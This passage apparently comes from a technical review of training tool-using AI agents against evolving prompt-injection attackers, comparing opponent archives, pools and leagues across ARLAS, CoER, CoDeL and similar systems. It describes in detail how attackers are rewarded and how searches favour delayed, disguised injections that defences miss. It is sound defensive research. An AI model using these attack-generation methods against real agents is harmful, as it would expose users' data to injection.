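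They also changed how programs earned points. Each opponent was worth a fixed number of points, split among the programs that beat it. If ten programs beat a one-point opponent, each gets 0.1, while the only program to beat another such opponent gets the whole point. This helps rare skills survive. A developer usually trains a single language-model agent, so point sharing doesn't apply, but the hall of fame can be used directly, with checkpoints of a user simulator or an injection attacker as the champions.

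An archive of past opponents discourages forgetting because a program loses points as soon as it loses an old skill. It also discourages cycling, because an opponent gains little by returning to a tactic that the other side still practises against. *Co-evolving Real-Time Strategy Game Micro* (2018), which evolves battle tactics for a strategy game, keeps such an archive, called a hall of fame, for both reasons.

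Casas (2015), in *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing*, describes an early objection. Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano evolved predator robots to catch prey robots, and suspected that as an archive grew, it would reward robots more for beating old opponents and less for beating the current one. In their experiments, robots that evolved against the whole hall of fame got better against the old robots in it, but were less effective than robots that evolved without it, according to *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019). The same paper adds that an archive may contain few really different opponents, so that robots overfit to it.

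One answer is to reserve some of the games for current opponents. *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2011) tests each program against four current opponents and eight drawn at random from the hall of fame, so a third of the games are against current opponents however long the run lasts.

### How ARLAS uses an archive

ARLAS, which Wang and colleagues developed mostly at Google, applies the idea to a tool-using language model. The agent does tasks on web pages in a test environment called BrowserGym, and its prompt contains invented personal data. The attacker reads the task and the page and adds a new injection before each of the agent's actions, up to five per episode. A program checks the agent's tool calls for the personal data by matching text, so it could miss a disguised leak, such as a password spelled backwards.

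The attacker earns a positive reward only for a leak. Training has two phases.

1. **Imitation.** Larger models (Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B) play both roles for 10,000 episodes. The smaller models that ARLAS trains (Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 14B) then learn to copy the episodes in which their side succeeded.
2. **Reinforcement learning.** In each iteration, the system collects 16 episodes for each of 128 tasks and updates both models with GRPO. It drops episodes with an advantage of zero, and a penalty keeps each model close to its imitation-trained version.

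The imitation phase matters because an attacker that never succeeds can't learn. If attacks work 3% of the time, about 61% of groups of 16 episodes contain no leak, and the attacker gets no training signal from them.

During reinforcement learning, the system draws the agent's opponent for each episode from all the attacker checkpoints so far, with equal probability, as in fictitious play. The agent can therefore still face an old attack after the current attacker has forgotten it. The attacker trains only against the latest agent, because Wang and colleagues want it to search for new weaknesses in the strongest defence so far. If it also met old agents, it could earn rewards by repeating attacks that worked only on them. The developer will deploy the agent and has no use for an attacker that can beat obsolete versions of it.

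However, ARLAS loses the guarantee of full fictitious play, so an attacker might still make the agent relapse by repeating one tactic, as the simulator could in the refund example.

### How quickly the newest attacker gets lost in the crowd

At iteration i, the newest attacker supplies only one episode in i. With 2,048 episodes per iteration, this gives:

| Iteration | Newest attacker's share | Episodes with it | Groups of 16 that never meet it |
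|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 2,048 | 0% |
| 5 | 20% | 410 | 3% |
| 10 | 10% | 205 | 19% |
| 15 | 6.7% | 137 | 33% |

By iteration 15, the agent never faces the newest attacker on a third of its tasks, and that attacker is the only one that has adapted to its current defences. If the newest attacker succeeds 17% of the time, the agent sees about 23 successful attacks from it, compared with about 350 if it trained against that attacker alone. Reserving a third of the episodes for the newest attacker, in the same proportion as the evolved programs' twelve opponents, would raise the 23 to about 116.

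The agent also trains more against early attackers than later ones. The first supplies 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/15 ≈ 3.3 iterations' worth of episodes, or 22% of the run, and the fifteenth supplies 0.4%. This is less of a problem if new attacks resemble old ones, because the agent can reuse its defences.

Drawing a new attacker for each episode adds noise too. GRPO compares 16 attempts at the same task, and one attempt may score better than another only because it faced a weaker attacker. Using the same attacker for all 16 attempts would remove this noise, but then at iteration 15 only eight or nine of the 128 tasks would involve the newest attacker.

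### What the ablation measured

To test the archive, Wang and colleagues trained another version of the Gemma system that always paired the latest agent with the latest attacker. They played every method's final agents against every method's final attackers on held-out BrowserGym tasks. The average attack success rate was 19% against the untrained model, 15% against the agent trained without the archive and 12% against the agent trained with it. Training against the latest attacker therefore accounts for four of the seven points of improvement, and the archive for the other three.

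These are averages over three training runs, so one run that was nine points worse than usual could produce a three-point gap. The agent trained with the archive did best against every attacker, but all of these comparisons use the same three runs, so their agreement doesn't rule out chance.

The researchers also tested the agents on AgentDojo, a separate benchmark with its own tasks and attacks:

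| Agent (Gemma 3 12B) | Attack success | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 6.3% | 24.4% |
| ART | 6.5% ± 0.1 | 25.7% ± 1.0 |
| ARLAS without the archive | 6.6% ± 0.1 | 23.5% ± 1.5 |
| SPAG | 5.4% ± 0.0 | 26.2% ± 1.0 |
| ARLAS | 5.4% ± 0.1 | 25.8% ± 0.1 |

The 1.2-point difference between the two versions of ARLAS is many times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance. It is still small, about one attacked episode in 83. The version without the archive did no better than the untrained model, which suggests that what it learned on BrowserGym did not transfer.

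SPAG's results weaken the case that the archive was essential. This earlier self-play method pairs the latest agent with the latest attacker, and it matched ARLAS on both measures without an archive. It may differ from ARLAS in other ways, so the table doesn't show what made up for the missing archive. Wang and colleagues ran these comparisons only on Gemma. Qwen3 14B was already hard to attack on AgentDojo, and ARLAS reduced attack success there only from 1.6% to 1.4%.

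### Did the archive prevent cycling?

Wang and colleagues give cycling as their reason for using an archive, but their ablation doesn't show that cycling happened, because it compares only final agents. Evidence of cycling would be a cross-play table for the version without the archive, with old defences disappearing and then returning. They publish stage-by-stage tables only for the version with the archive, so they assumed the cycling rather than observed it.

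At least two other explanations fit the three-point gain. A mixture of attackers is more varied than a single one, which reduces overfitting. The full system also produced the strongest attacker of any method, so its agent may have learned more by training against it. ART, which trains the agent against a frozen attacker that revises its failed attempts, produced an agent that performed about as well as the one from ARLAS without the archive. Cycling could explain why training against an attacker that kept learning was no better than training against a frozen one, but so could slow learning by the attacker.

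The variant without the archive probably also kept the penalty for drifting from the imitation-trained model, because the researchers describe only the choice of opponents as different. That penalty damps cycles by itself, so a comparison without it might show a larger benefit from the archive.

The tables for the full system do show whether the agent forgot anything while it had the archive. They compare the base model, the imitation-trained model and the checkpoints from iterations 5, 10 and 15. For Gemma, each attacker succeeded less often against more heavily trained agents, while later attackers succeeded more often against any given agent. This is the pattern of steady progress on both sides. For Qwen, the attack success rates in per cent were:

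| | Base attacker | Imitation attacker | Attacker 5 | Attacker 10 | Attacker 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base agent | 4 | 3 | 7 | 10 | 12 |
| Imitation agent | 2 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| Agent 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| Agent 10 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Agent 15 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 9 | 17 |

Agent 15 is on average only half a point worse than the best earlier agent against the four earlier attackers, a difference well within the noise. But it had little to forget, because the base model was already almost as good against them.

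The last column shows a weakness in the final agent. Attacker 15 succeeded against agent 15 in 17% of episodes (±2), compared with 12% (±1) against the untrained model and 10% (±1) against agent 10. The final agent did finish more tasks under this attack, 38% against the base model's 30%. Dilution could explain the weakness, since agent 15 had barely trained against attacker 15, if at all. It may also be that attacker 15 had trained to beat the latest agents, so we would expect it to do better against agent 15 than against an older one. A developer who looked only at the average over all attackers would miss this weakness in the latest agent, which is the one they would deploy.

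Both tables could also miss a loop that took fewer than five iterations, since it could fall between the saved stages. They also average three runs, so if each run cycled at a different time, the average could look smooth.

Wang and colleagues measured how much the injections from all attackers up to a given stage differed from one another. The average difference kept growing up to iteration 10, which is some indirect evidence that the attackers weren't returning to old texts, since doing so would add little variety. This measurement also comes from the system with the archive, so it can't show what happens without one.

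### AdvSim2Real: storing the attacks instead of the attackers

An archive can hold texts instead of models. *AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) trains a web agent with 4 billion parameters to fill in forms. A second language model plays the website by predicting the next page after each action, and a third judges whether the agent completed the task. The attacker can add one instruction to a page during each task, and it earns a reward only when it turns a success into a failure. The system takes an attempt that succeeded without an attack, replays it up to a chosen step, inserts the instruction and lets the agent continue.

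After each round, Hashmi and colleagues' system stores the inputs of the new attacks. It discards the agent's replies and the judge's verdicts because both reflect an older version of the agent. When a stored attack comes up again, the current agent makes several new attempts and the judge grades those.

Half of the agent's training tasks contain new attacks, a quarter contain stored attacks and a quarter contain no attacks. The newest attacker's share stays at half as the store grows. If the method ran for 15 rounds, each earlier round's attacks would make up about 1.8% of the tasks, compared with 6.7% per attacker in ARLAS.

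The update also gives each task a weight that depends on p, the current agent's success rate on it:

weight = 1 − 2 × |p − ½|, but never less than 0.1.

An attack that the agent survives in three out of six attempts gets the full weight of 1, and one that it survives in five out of six gets 0.33. If the agent always survives an attack, it learns nothing from that attack through GRPO. So a stored attack regains its influence as the agent starts to forget the defence, and no one has to decide which old attacks still matter.

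Hashmi and colleagues ran three rounds, after an earlier stage of training without attacks. They saved the attackers too, but used them only for testing. The shares of 150 tasks that the agent completed, in per cent, were:

| | No attack | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 | Attacker 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before round 1 | 79.3 | 57.1 | 52.4 | 53.6 |
| Agent 1 | 77.3 | 55.1 | 52.7 | 53.3 |
| Agent 2 | 78.0 | 62.0 | 54.4 | 52.9 |
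| Agent 3 | 81.3 | 62.9 | 54.9 | 54.7 |

Agent 3 did at least as well as agents 1 and 2 against both earlier attackers, so the table shows no forgetting. The gain over the three rounds was largest against attacker 1, at 5.8 points, and smallest against attacker 3, at 1.1. The agent had practised longest against attacker 1's texts, which could explain the difference, though the smaller gains are within the variation between test runs.

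Hashmi and colleagues did not test a version without the store, so we can't tell whether it prevented forgetting, and they acknowledge that they have not isolated its effect. They also trained each model once and repeated only the tests, so we don't know how much the results would vary between training runs. Three rounds may also be too few for much forgetting to occur.

They also tested the agent against Kimi-K3, a much larger model that took no part in training. Under Kimi-K3's attacks, the untrained agent completed 23.0% of tasks, and agents 1, 2 and 3 completed 29.7%, 30.3% and 30.7%. Most of the gain came in the first round, when the store was still empty. The two rounds that used stored attacks added only one percentage point.

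### Active Attacks: a growing store and a fresh attacker

Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, work with chat models and no tools. A small attacker writes short prompts, and a classifier rewards it when the target model gives a harmful reply. The attacker trains with a method that aims to produce many different successful prompts instead of only the best one, but it still tends to settle on a few easy types. Yun and colleagues add the following steps every 1,000 updates:

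1. They train the target to refuse all the successful prompts collected so far, using refusals that the target itself wrote when told to refuse.
2. They reset the attacker to its starting weights and empty its memory of recent attempts.
3. The new attacker starts searching against the improved target.

The researchers keep the prompt collection through every reset. At the end, they train the target on prompts from all the rounds together, so that the final model doesn't depend on the order in which the prompts were introduced.

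In ARLAS, one attacker keeps learning, so it can build on its earlier skill but may also get stuck on an old strategy. Resetting the attacker discards that skill and starts the search again. A new attacker might rediscover an old attack, but the attack should no longer earn much reward because the target has already trained on it. This works only if the target keeps its defence, so each round trains the target on the entire collection.

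Yun and colleagues compared targets trained on prompts from the ordinary attacker with targets trained on prompts from Active Attacks. With Qwen2.5-1.5B as the target, 31.28% of the Active Attacks prompts succeeded against the model trained on ordinary prompts, while 0.07% of the ordinary prompts succeeded against the model trained on Active Attacks prompts. The 31.28% figure had a standard deviation of about 25 points across the three runs. Across four target models and six sources of attacks, the average defence rate was 99.7% with Active Attacks and 91.0% with the ordinary attacker. The extra training added 1 hour 18 minutes to a run of 22 hours 34 minutes, and scores on six general benchmarks barely changed.

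These results favour the whole procedure, but they don't show how much the growing store and the resets each contributed. The test also used attackers that had already finished training, rather than a new one trained against the final target. All the defended Go programs failed when tested against newly trained attackers.

### Checkpoints, conversations or texts

A stored attacker takes up much more space than a stored attack, but both are easy to store. ARLAS trains a set of added weights on top of a fixed model. For Gemma 3 12B, these are roughly 500 million weights, or about 1 GB per checkpoint, compared with about 24 GB for the whole model, so 15 attackers fit on an ordinary disk. The injections from 15 iterations would number at most 2,048 × 5 × 15 = 153,600, and at 500 bytes each they would take up less than 100 MB. The bigger burden of keeping attackers is computation, because a model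 has to write a new attack at every step.

| | Attacker checkpoint | Whole conversation | Attack text |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent gets | New attacks in an old style | An old agent's replies to old attacks | The same attack again |
| Fits a new page or task | Yes | No | Only if the text is general |
| Use in reinforcement learning | Directly | Only for imitation | With new attempts by the agent |
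| Main risk | Many near-identical copies | Copying an outdated agent | Memorising the wording |

Saved whole conversations are the least useful for reinforcement learning, because GRPO needs attempts by the current agent. The agent could still learn to imitate the old replies that worked, much as the average network does in neural fictitious self-play.

Attack texts go stale when they refer to a particular situation. An injection that mentions a certain form field makes no sense on a page without that field. Hashmi and colleagues reduce this problem by storing each attack with its task and having the model that plays the website write the instruction into the page in a suitable style. A checkpoint in ARLAS avoids the problem because it reads the current page first, but its general approach is still stale because it stopped changing when the system saved the checkpoint.

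The difference between storing checkpoints and storing texts is much larger for a user simulator. Suppose a customer in a stored conversation gave only half the digits when asked for an order number. If the current agent asks for an email address, the recorded answer makes no sense. A developer could reuse the customer's opening message, but everything after it depends on what the agent says. A simulator checkpoint can respond to any question and play a new customer with a new claim, so the evidence from stored attack texts is little help in deciding how to preserve difficult users.

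## Choosing which past opponents to keep

An archive that keeps every past opponent becomes harder to use as training goes on. Each checkpoint adds another model to store and run, the agent learns to beat old opponents every time and gains little from playing them, and the newest opponent gets a shrinking share of the episodes, as it did in ARLAS. An opponent pool limits all three problems by keeping only some past opponents and setting how often each one plays.

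A developer could also keep no past opponents. *RL-ADA* (2026) trains a dialogue agent against a simulated customer, using only the latest version of each. The weaker side retrains against a frozen copy of the other on recent conversations, 70% of them failures and 30% successes. The successes are included to prevent forgetting, but they protect only the skills that recent conversations still use. In IB-RL, Wang and colleagues also trained a sales agent against its current simulated customer, and found that the agent's success with a separate, fixed customer rose early in training and then declined.

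### A recent window or a random past version

The simplest selection rule is to keep the most recent opponents and delete the rest. This removes stale opponents, but a short window makes relapses easier. Suppose the store in the refund example holds only the last two tactics. Once it contains B and C, the agent settles on the balanced policy a4. If the simulator then plays B twice, the store contains only B and the agent switches back to a2. With the full archive, the switch took six rounds.

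*Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017) compared windows of past opponents of different lengths. The researchers trained simulated bodies, a four-legged "ant" and a two-legged "humanoid", to compete in games such as sumo. When two ants raced and each trained only against the other's latest version, one pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. Training against random older versions was more stable.

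For sumo, they drew each opponent at random from versions δv to v, where v is the newest version and δ sets the length of the window. They trained one agent with each of four values of δ, then played the four agents against one another throughout training. The average share of games won was:

| Opponents drawn from | Humanoid | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| The latest version only (δ = 1) | 25% | 34% |
| The newest fifth (δ = 0.8) | 40% | 36% |
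| The newest half (δ = 0.5) | 63% | 36% |
| All versions (δ = 0) | 35% | 50% |

Training against only the opponent's latest version was worst for both the ant and the humanoid, but the best window of past versions differed between them. Bansal and colleagues suggest the windows differ because an untrained humanoid can't stand up, so beating it teaches nothing, while an untrained ant in a small ring is still a fair opponent. Some of the differences could also be luck, since there was only one agent per setting.

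A language-model opponent probably falls somewhere between the two. Its first version already writes fluently, but it may refuse to attack or attack so badly that the agent always wins. Preparing the opponent before the first round should make its early checkpoints more useful. In CoER, Zhang and colleagues do this by fine-tuning the attacker on 3,995 conversations in which DeepSeek V4 Pro or Seed2.0 successfully attacked the untrained agent.

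The rule for choosing opponents may matter less than having some variety among them. *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026) trains language models by having them compete on mathematics problems, and compares four such rules. A model trained alone scored 0.857 on the MATH benchmark, while the four rules gave scores between 0.861 and 0.878. The best rule moved gradually towards harder opponents, but the ranking is uncertain because the default rule ran for eight iterations and the other three for only two.

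### How CoER fills its pool

CoER selects opponents by how well they perform. It trains a tool-using agent and an injection attacker together, both starting from Qwen3.5-9B, and keeps a pool of past versions of each. Each pool has four slots, and a model can play only while it occupies one. The procedure is the same for both sides:

1. Every ten updates, the system saves a copy of the current model as a candidate.
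2. Every 20 updates, it considers changing the pool. One new candidate can take a slot on probation while established models hold the other three.
3. The candidate stays on probation until it has at least 32 scored episodes in each of seven task suites, such as banking, travel and shopping, or 224 in total. In any suite where it still needs episodes, the system picks it 75% of the time.
4. Once it has enough episodes, the candidate receives a fitness score. The system averages up to 200 recent rewards in each suite and then averages the seven results, so that a model can't earn a high score from one easy suite.
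5. Each established model receives a weight equal to its fitness minus the lowest fitness in the group, plus 0.01. The system fills the slots by drawing models in proportion to their weights, without picking the same one twice.
6. If there are at least twice as many established models as slots for them, only the better half can enter the draw.

For an attacker, the reward in step 4 is 1 for a successful attack and 0 otherwise. With five invented attackers and three open slots, the draw would look like this:

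| Attacker | Fitness | Weight | Chance of the first slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 35% |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 27% |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 22% |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 15% |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 2% |

The extra 0.01 gives attacker 5 about an 8% chance of being picked across the three slots. The weights depend only on the differences between the attackers' fitnesses, so adding 0.3 to every fitness would not change them.

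The scores behind these gaps are noisy. If an attacker succeeds 30% of the time, its measured success rate has a standard error of about three points after 224 episodes, nearly as large as the gaps between the first three attackers in the table. The standard error falls to about one point if the attacker fills its quota of 200 rewards in every suite.

The fitness rule is also not designed to detect forgetting. As the agent learns to resist an attacker, that attacker's fitness falls and it becomes likely to lose its slot. If the agent later forgets the defence, the attacker's score doesn't rise, because it is no longer playing. The rule might still bring back an early attacker by accident, because one that left the pool with a high score against a weak agent would keep that score. The store in AdvSim2Real handles forgetting better, because a stored attack gains weight when the agent starts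 to fail against it.

The rule also doesn't check whether the models in the pool differ, so three near-copies of one strong attacker could fill three slots. With user simulators, these might be three customers who all make unjustified demands, and an agent that trained mostly with them would drift towards the strict policy a1. AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft, also favours past opponents that are hard to beat, as the next section explains.

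### How often the agent meets each opponent

CoER divides its attacked episodes among four pairings:

| Attacker | Agent | Share | Which side trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | Current | 40% | Both |
| Past | Current | 25% | Agent |
| Current | Past | 25% | Attacker |
| Fixed template | Current | 10% | Agent |

The current agent takes part in 75% of these episodes. It meets the current attacker in 0.40/0.75 ≈ 53% of its attacked episodes, a past attacker in 0.25/0.75 ≈ 33%, and a fixed template in 0.10/0.75 ≈ 13%. The current attacker takes part in 65% and meets a past agent in about 38% of its episodes. A quarter of the training tasks contain no attack and train only the agent. If we count those, past attackers appear in about 23% of the agent's training episodes.

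These shares don't change as training continues. At update 430, when Zhang and colleagues saved the agent they selected, the system would have stored about 43 versions of each side. Drawing uniformly from all of them would have given the newest attacker about 2% of the episodes. Under CoER it gets 53%, which is below the two-thirds share at which the refund agent would start to abandon a4.

Serving past opponents takes 29% of the GPUs used for this stage. Of the 56 GPUs, 16 update the two models and 40 run the episodes, including eight that serve past attackers and eight that serve past agents. That share stays fixed because there are always four slots per side. Keeping all 43 versions ready in the same way would take more than ten times as many GPUs for past opponents.

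CoER trains with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which uses an extra network to predict the reward and updates the model according to how far the actual reward differs from the prediction. PPO therefore needs only one attempt per task, whereas GRPO compares a group of attempts that may have faced different opponents. The outcome of a PPO attempt still depends partly on which attacker the agent happened to meet. Zhang and colleagues chose PPO because a GRPO training step took seven to eight times as long on the same GPUs.

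### What the pool added

To test the pool, the researchers trained four versions of the system and ran each on the same 1,187 attacked tasks, before any later refinement. All four used fixed templates in 10% of attacked episodes. The version without history paired the two current models in the other 90%, while the versions with history paired them in 40% and used past opponents in 50%. The last two columns of the table show how often each version's attacker succeeded against two frozen agents, counting only episodes in which the agent reached an injection.

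| Past opponents in training | Attack success | Safe task completion | Attacker against the untrained agent | Attacker against the co-trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.48% | 51.73% | 57.40% | 27.40% |
| Past attackers only | 27.97% | 52.15% | 58.20% | 27.70% |
| Past agents only | 27.55% | 52.65% | 63.10% | 29.15% |
| Both | 26.37% | 54.09% | 65.65% | 29.78% |

Past attackers are the part of the pool that should prevent forgetting, but keeping only past attackers raised safe task completion by just 0.42 points, or five tasks out of 1,187. Keeping only past agents did slightly better, even though the current agent then trained on only half of the attacked episodes. Keeping both added 28 safely completed tasks compared with keeping no history.

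Zhang and colleagues conclude that earlier attacks and varied defensive behaviour both contribute. This is plausible, but they trained each version only once, and a single rate from 1,187 tasks has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Another training run could easily reorder the first three rows, and the 2.4-point gain from using both is small enough that it might not recur.

The attacker columns are relevant to ARLAS's choice to train its attacker only against the latest agent. In CoER, practising against past agents made the attacker much stronger against the untrained agent, but that agent is the oldest opponent, so the attacker had already practised against agents much like it. Against the co-trained agent, the attacker trained with both kinds of history did only 2.4 points better than the one trained with none. The worry behind ARLAS's choice, that training against old agents rewards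 outdated attacks, may therefore still be justified.

The researchers also tested some finished models three times with different random seeds:

| Training | Attack success | Safe task completion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.31% | 39.60% |
| Agent only, against fixed templates | 31.03% | 46.70% |
| Both sides, no past opponents | 28.14% | 52.93% |
| Both sides, with the pool | 25.78% | 54.84% |

Most of the improvement came before the pool was added. Only the test was repeated across the three seeds, so the small variation between them (about one point or less in attack success) doesn't show how much another training run would differ. The two co-trained agents also came from different points in training, update 550 without the pool and update 430 with it.

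The training records are better evidence about cycling than these final scores. In the first third of the run with the pool, the current attacker succeeded against the current agent 1.8 points less often than past attackers did. In the last third, it succeeded 7.6 points more often. Throughout the run, the current attacker also did better against past agents than against the current one, by 5.5 points at first and 4.3 later. We would expect this if both sides were improving. If the agent had been losing its old defences, past attackers should have caught up with the current one.

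These figures are less reliable than a cross-play table because the tasks and the members of the pool changed during the run. The researchers also didn't publish the same comparison for a run without the pool. No past models played in such a run, so they would have had to save its checkpoints and test them afterwards. Without that comparison, we don't know whether the pool prevented any forgetting or whether there was none to prevent.

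### Refinement with past attackers

After this stage, CoER has its past attackers attack two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, while those models carry out the training tasks. A program keeps only the runs in which the task was finished and the attack failed. The agent then learns to imitate 5,760 selected runs, about 15% of which contain no triggered attack. This step cut attack success from 25.78% to 0.22% and raised safe task completion from 54.84% to 76.24%. It reduced attack success about ten times as much as the pool did.

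The researchers varied the agent's starting point and the source of its demonstrations separately. The number of demonstrations, the models that produced them and the training settings stayed the same.

| Starting point | Attacks during the demonstrations | Attack success | Safe task completion | Attack success, eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | Fixed | 15.00% | 58.97% | 23.00% |
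| Untrained model | From past attackers | 5.98% | 66.98% | 11.96% |
| Co-trained agent | Fixed | 9.01% | 65.04% | 15.00% |
| Co-trained agent | From past attackers | 0.25% | 75.40% | 4.97% |

Starting from the co-trained agent and using demonstrations from past attackers each helped, whichever version of the other it was combined with. With demonstrations from past attackers, starting from the co-trained agent raised safe task completion by 8.42 points. When training started from that agent, replacing fixed attacks with past attackers raised it by 10.36 points. Even an untrained model that only imitated safe runs under fixed attacks ended with a 15.00% attack success rate, well below the 25.78% that co-training with the pool had reached.

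The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of keeping old opponents. The co-trained agent trained with the pool, and the comparison included no agent trained without it. The demonstrations came from several past attackers or from fixed attacks, but never from the latest attacker alone. The results therefore show that attackers produced by co-training are a good source of demonstrations, and those demonstrations would be useful even if the agent never forgot anything.

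### What the last three tests say about forgetting and exploitability

**Repeated attacks by past attackers.** The last column of the table comes from a test in which four past attackers each made two attempts at every task. A task counted as lost if any of the eight attempts succeeded. The final agent lost three tasks (0.25%) after one attempt, 15 after two, 37 after four and 59 (4.97%) after eight, so the single-attempt rate greatly understates the risk from an attacker that can try again.

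This is the closest CoER comes to a test of forgetting, because the final agent faces past opponents. The agent still defended well against them, but we can't calculate F because the researchers don't report how earlier agents did against the same four attackers. Those attackers also supplied attacks for the demonstrations, so the agent had just revised its defences against them. A better test of memory would train the agent on something else for a while before bringing the attackers back.

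The four attackers are checkpoints from one run, so they probably behave alike in many ways. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) combined three different attackers against each of three commercial models and found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best single attacker did. The combined test had three times the budget, which accounts for some of the gain, but the result suggests that a pool benefits from attackers with different origins.

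The researchers froze the final agent and continued training an attacker against it to look for weaknesses that past attackers had missed. The attacker's success rate started at 0.36%, peaked at 0.59% (seven successful attacks), and then fell to between 0.19% and 0.35%.

The low figure is encouraging but may be too optimistic as an estimate of the agent's worst case. The attacker started from a checkpoint of the same co-training run and had the same underlying model as the agent, so it wasn't a fresh opponent. It also had very little to learn from, because at a success rate of 0.36%, only about one episode in 280 earns the reward for a successful attack, and nearly all the others earn the same small formatting bonus.

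The researchers also tested the agents on AgentLAB, a benchmark in which GPT-5.4, a model from a different family than CoER's own attackers, writes the attacks and can revise a failed one once. Attack success was 37.4% against the untrained agent, 15.8% against the co-trained agent and 14.1% against the final one. The demonstrations had cut the success rate of CoER's own attackers to 0.2%, but they made little difference here. This gap suggests that the agent overfit to the attackers in the pool, though AgentLAB also uses kinds of attack goals that were missing from training, which may explain part of it. Safe task completion still rose from 70.4% to 77.1%.

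### CoDeL: a population of attack texts

In CoDeL, Yang and colleagues keep a different kind of population. GLM-5.2, used without further training, writes the injections, and a search program decides which kinds to try next. For each task, the program builds a tree that branches first on the turn when the injection appears, then on how it is disguised, then on its exact text. The trees start with 20 hand-written attack patterns. In each of up to 12 rounds, the system tries 15 attacks per task on the current agent and trains the agent on the results.

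At each branching point, the program first tries any option it hasn't tried yet. After that, it picks the option with the highest value of

(successes / tries) × average delay + 1.414 × √(ln(tries at the parent) / tries),

where the delay is how long the agent carried on normally after reading a successful injection, on a scale from 0 to 1. Yang and colleagues favour delayed attacks because defences trained on blunt ones tend to miss them.

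The counts carry over from round to round while the agent changes, so an attack that stops working gradually loses priority. But the second term grows while an option goes unused, so the program eventually retries old attacks. Suppose one disguise has succeeded in 10 of 40 tries and another in 30 of 60, both with an average delay of 0.4. Their values are 0.58 and 0.59, so the program picks the second disguise. If that disguise keeps succeeding half the time, the program returns to the first after about four more tries. If the agent has forgotten its defence by then, the first disguise will succeed and its value will rise again. CoER has no equivalent check on models that have left its pool.

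However, the tree only records how attacks performed. The agent trains on attacks found in the current round, mixed with ordinary tasks, and doesn't practise against an old attack until the search returns to it.

The success rate of the attacks found in each round fell from 29.4% to 3.2% over ten rounds. When Yang and colleagues froze the agent and let the search continue, the rate rose from 27.3% to 66.2%, so the fall in the full system wasn't due to the search running out of effective attacks. An agent trained on a fixed set of attacks ended with a 9.7% attack success rate on AgentDojo, compared with 4.2% for the full system. These results support searching for new attacks. However, the researchers didn't compare their trees with trees that start afresh each round, or retest later agents on the attacks from early rounds, so the results don't show whether keeping old attacks helped.

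CoDeL is much cheaper to run than CoER's pool. A full run takes about 14 hours on one machine with eight GPUs, plus about 2,000 calls to GLM-5.2, which cost roughly $20. CoDeL doesn't need GPUs to serve old attackers, because the same model writes every attack.

This arrangement might suit user simulators better than an archive of recorded conversations would. A stored instruction, such as "your claim is valid, but give only half of the order number at first", works with any agent, unlike a recorded reply. Sharma and colleagues already evolve tactical instructions of this kind. One simulator could play every stored customer if it followed the instructions closely enough to keep the customers distinct.

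## League training with specialised opponents

A league trains several models at the same time and gives them different roles. One opponent may be trained only to exploit flaws in the current agent, while another is trained to find tactics that no stored agent can handle. In CoER, by contrast, the past attackers are all saved copies of one model that had the same role throughout the run. Policy-space response oracles also build a growing population, but they add every member in the same way.

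The best-known league produced AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, report that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. They chose a league because StarCraft has a vast number of strategies that beat one another in cycles.

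### Three jobs in one league

Every member of the league began as a network trained to imitate human players on 971,000 recorded games. StarCraft players choose one of three "races", which have different units and need different strategies. For each race, the league had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters, so twelve models trained at once. Each regularly added a frozen copy of itself to the league, which had almost 900 copies after 44 days.

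| | Main agent | Main exploiter | League exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | Become the strong final player | Find flaws in the current main agents | Find blind spots of the whole league |
| Opponents | 35% current main agents; 50% all stored players; 15% old main agents it can no longer beat, and past main exploiters | Current main agents, with some practice against older ones if it wins less than 20% of the time | All stored players |
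| Adds a copy | Every 2 billion steps | On beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | On beating every stored player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
| Reset | Never | After every copy | 25% chance after every copy |

A main exploiter only has to beat the main agents, not play well in general. If it finds one surprise attack that works, its frozen copy stays in the league and the main agents have to learn to counter it. The reset then returns the exploiter to its imitation-trained weights, so its next search starts from ordinary human play rather than from the attack it just used.

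The 15% share directly counters forgetting. When a main agent starts losing to an older main agent, it plays the older one again in these games. If the agent has forgotten nothing and no past exploiter is strong against it, it plays the current main agents instead. The system can detect these cases because it keeps replaying stored players and updating a table of win rates.

### Weighting opponents by how hard they are to beat

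AlphaStar chooses stored opponents by prioritized fictitious self-play, which spends fewer games than an equal draw on players the agent nearly always beats. It gives each stored opponent a weight f(x), where x is the agent's current chance of beating it, and then

chance of drawing an opponent = f(x) for that opponent / sum of f(x) over all stored opponents.

Vinyals and colleagues use two weighting functions. The default, (1 − x)^p, favours the hardest opponents, more strongly as p increases. The other, x(1 − x), favours opponents of about the agent's own strength. AlphaStar uses it for main exploiters and struggling main agents, because they would learn little from constant defeats.

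Suppose the refund agent currently follows the strict policy a1 and the store holds a simulator for each of the three tactics. The shares of its training conversations would be:

| Stored simulator | x | Equal shares | (1 − x) | (1 − x)² | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (unjustified demands) | 0.9 | 33% | 8% | 1% | 18% |
| B (muddled valid claims) | 0.2 | 33% | 62% | 79% | 33% |
| C (digressions) | 0.6 | 33% | 31% | 20% | 49% |

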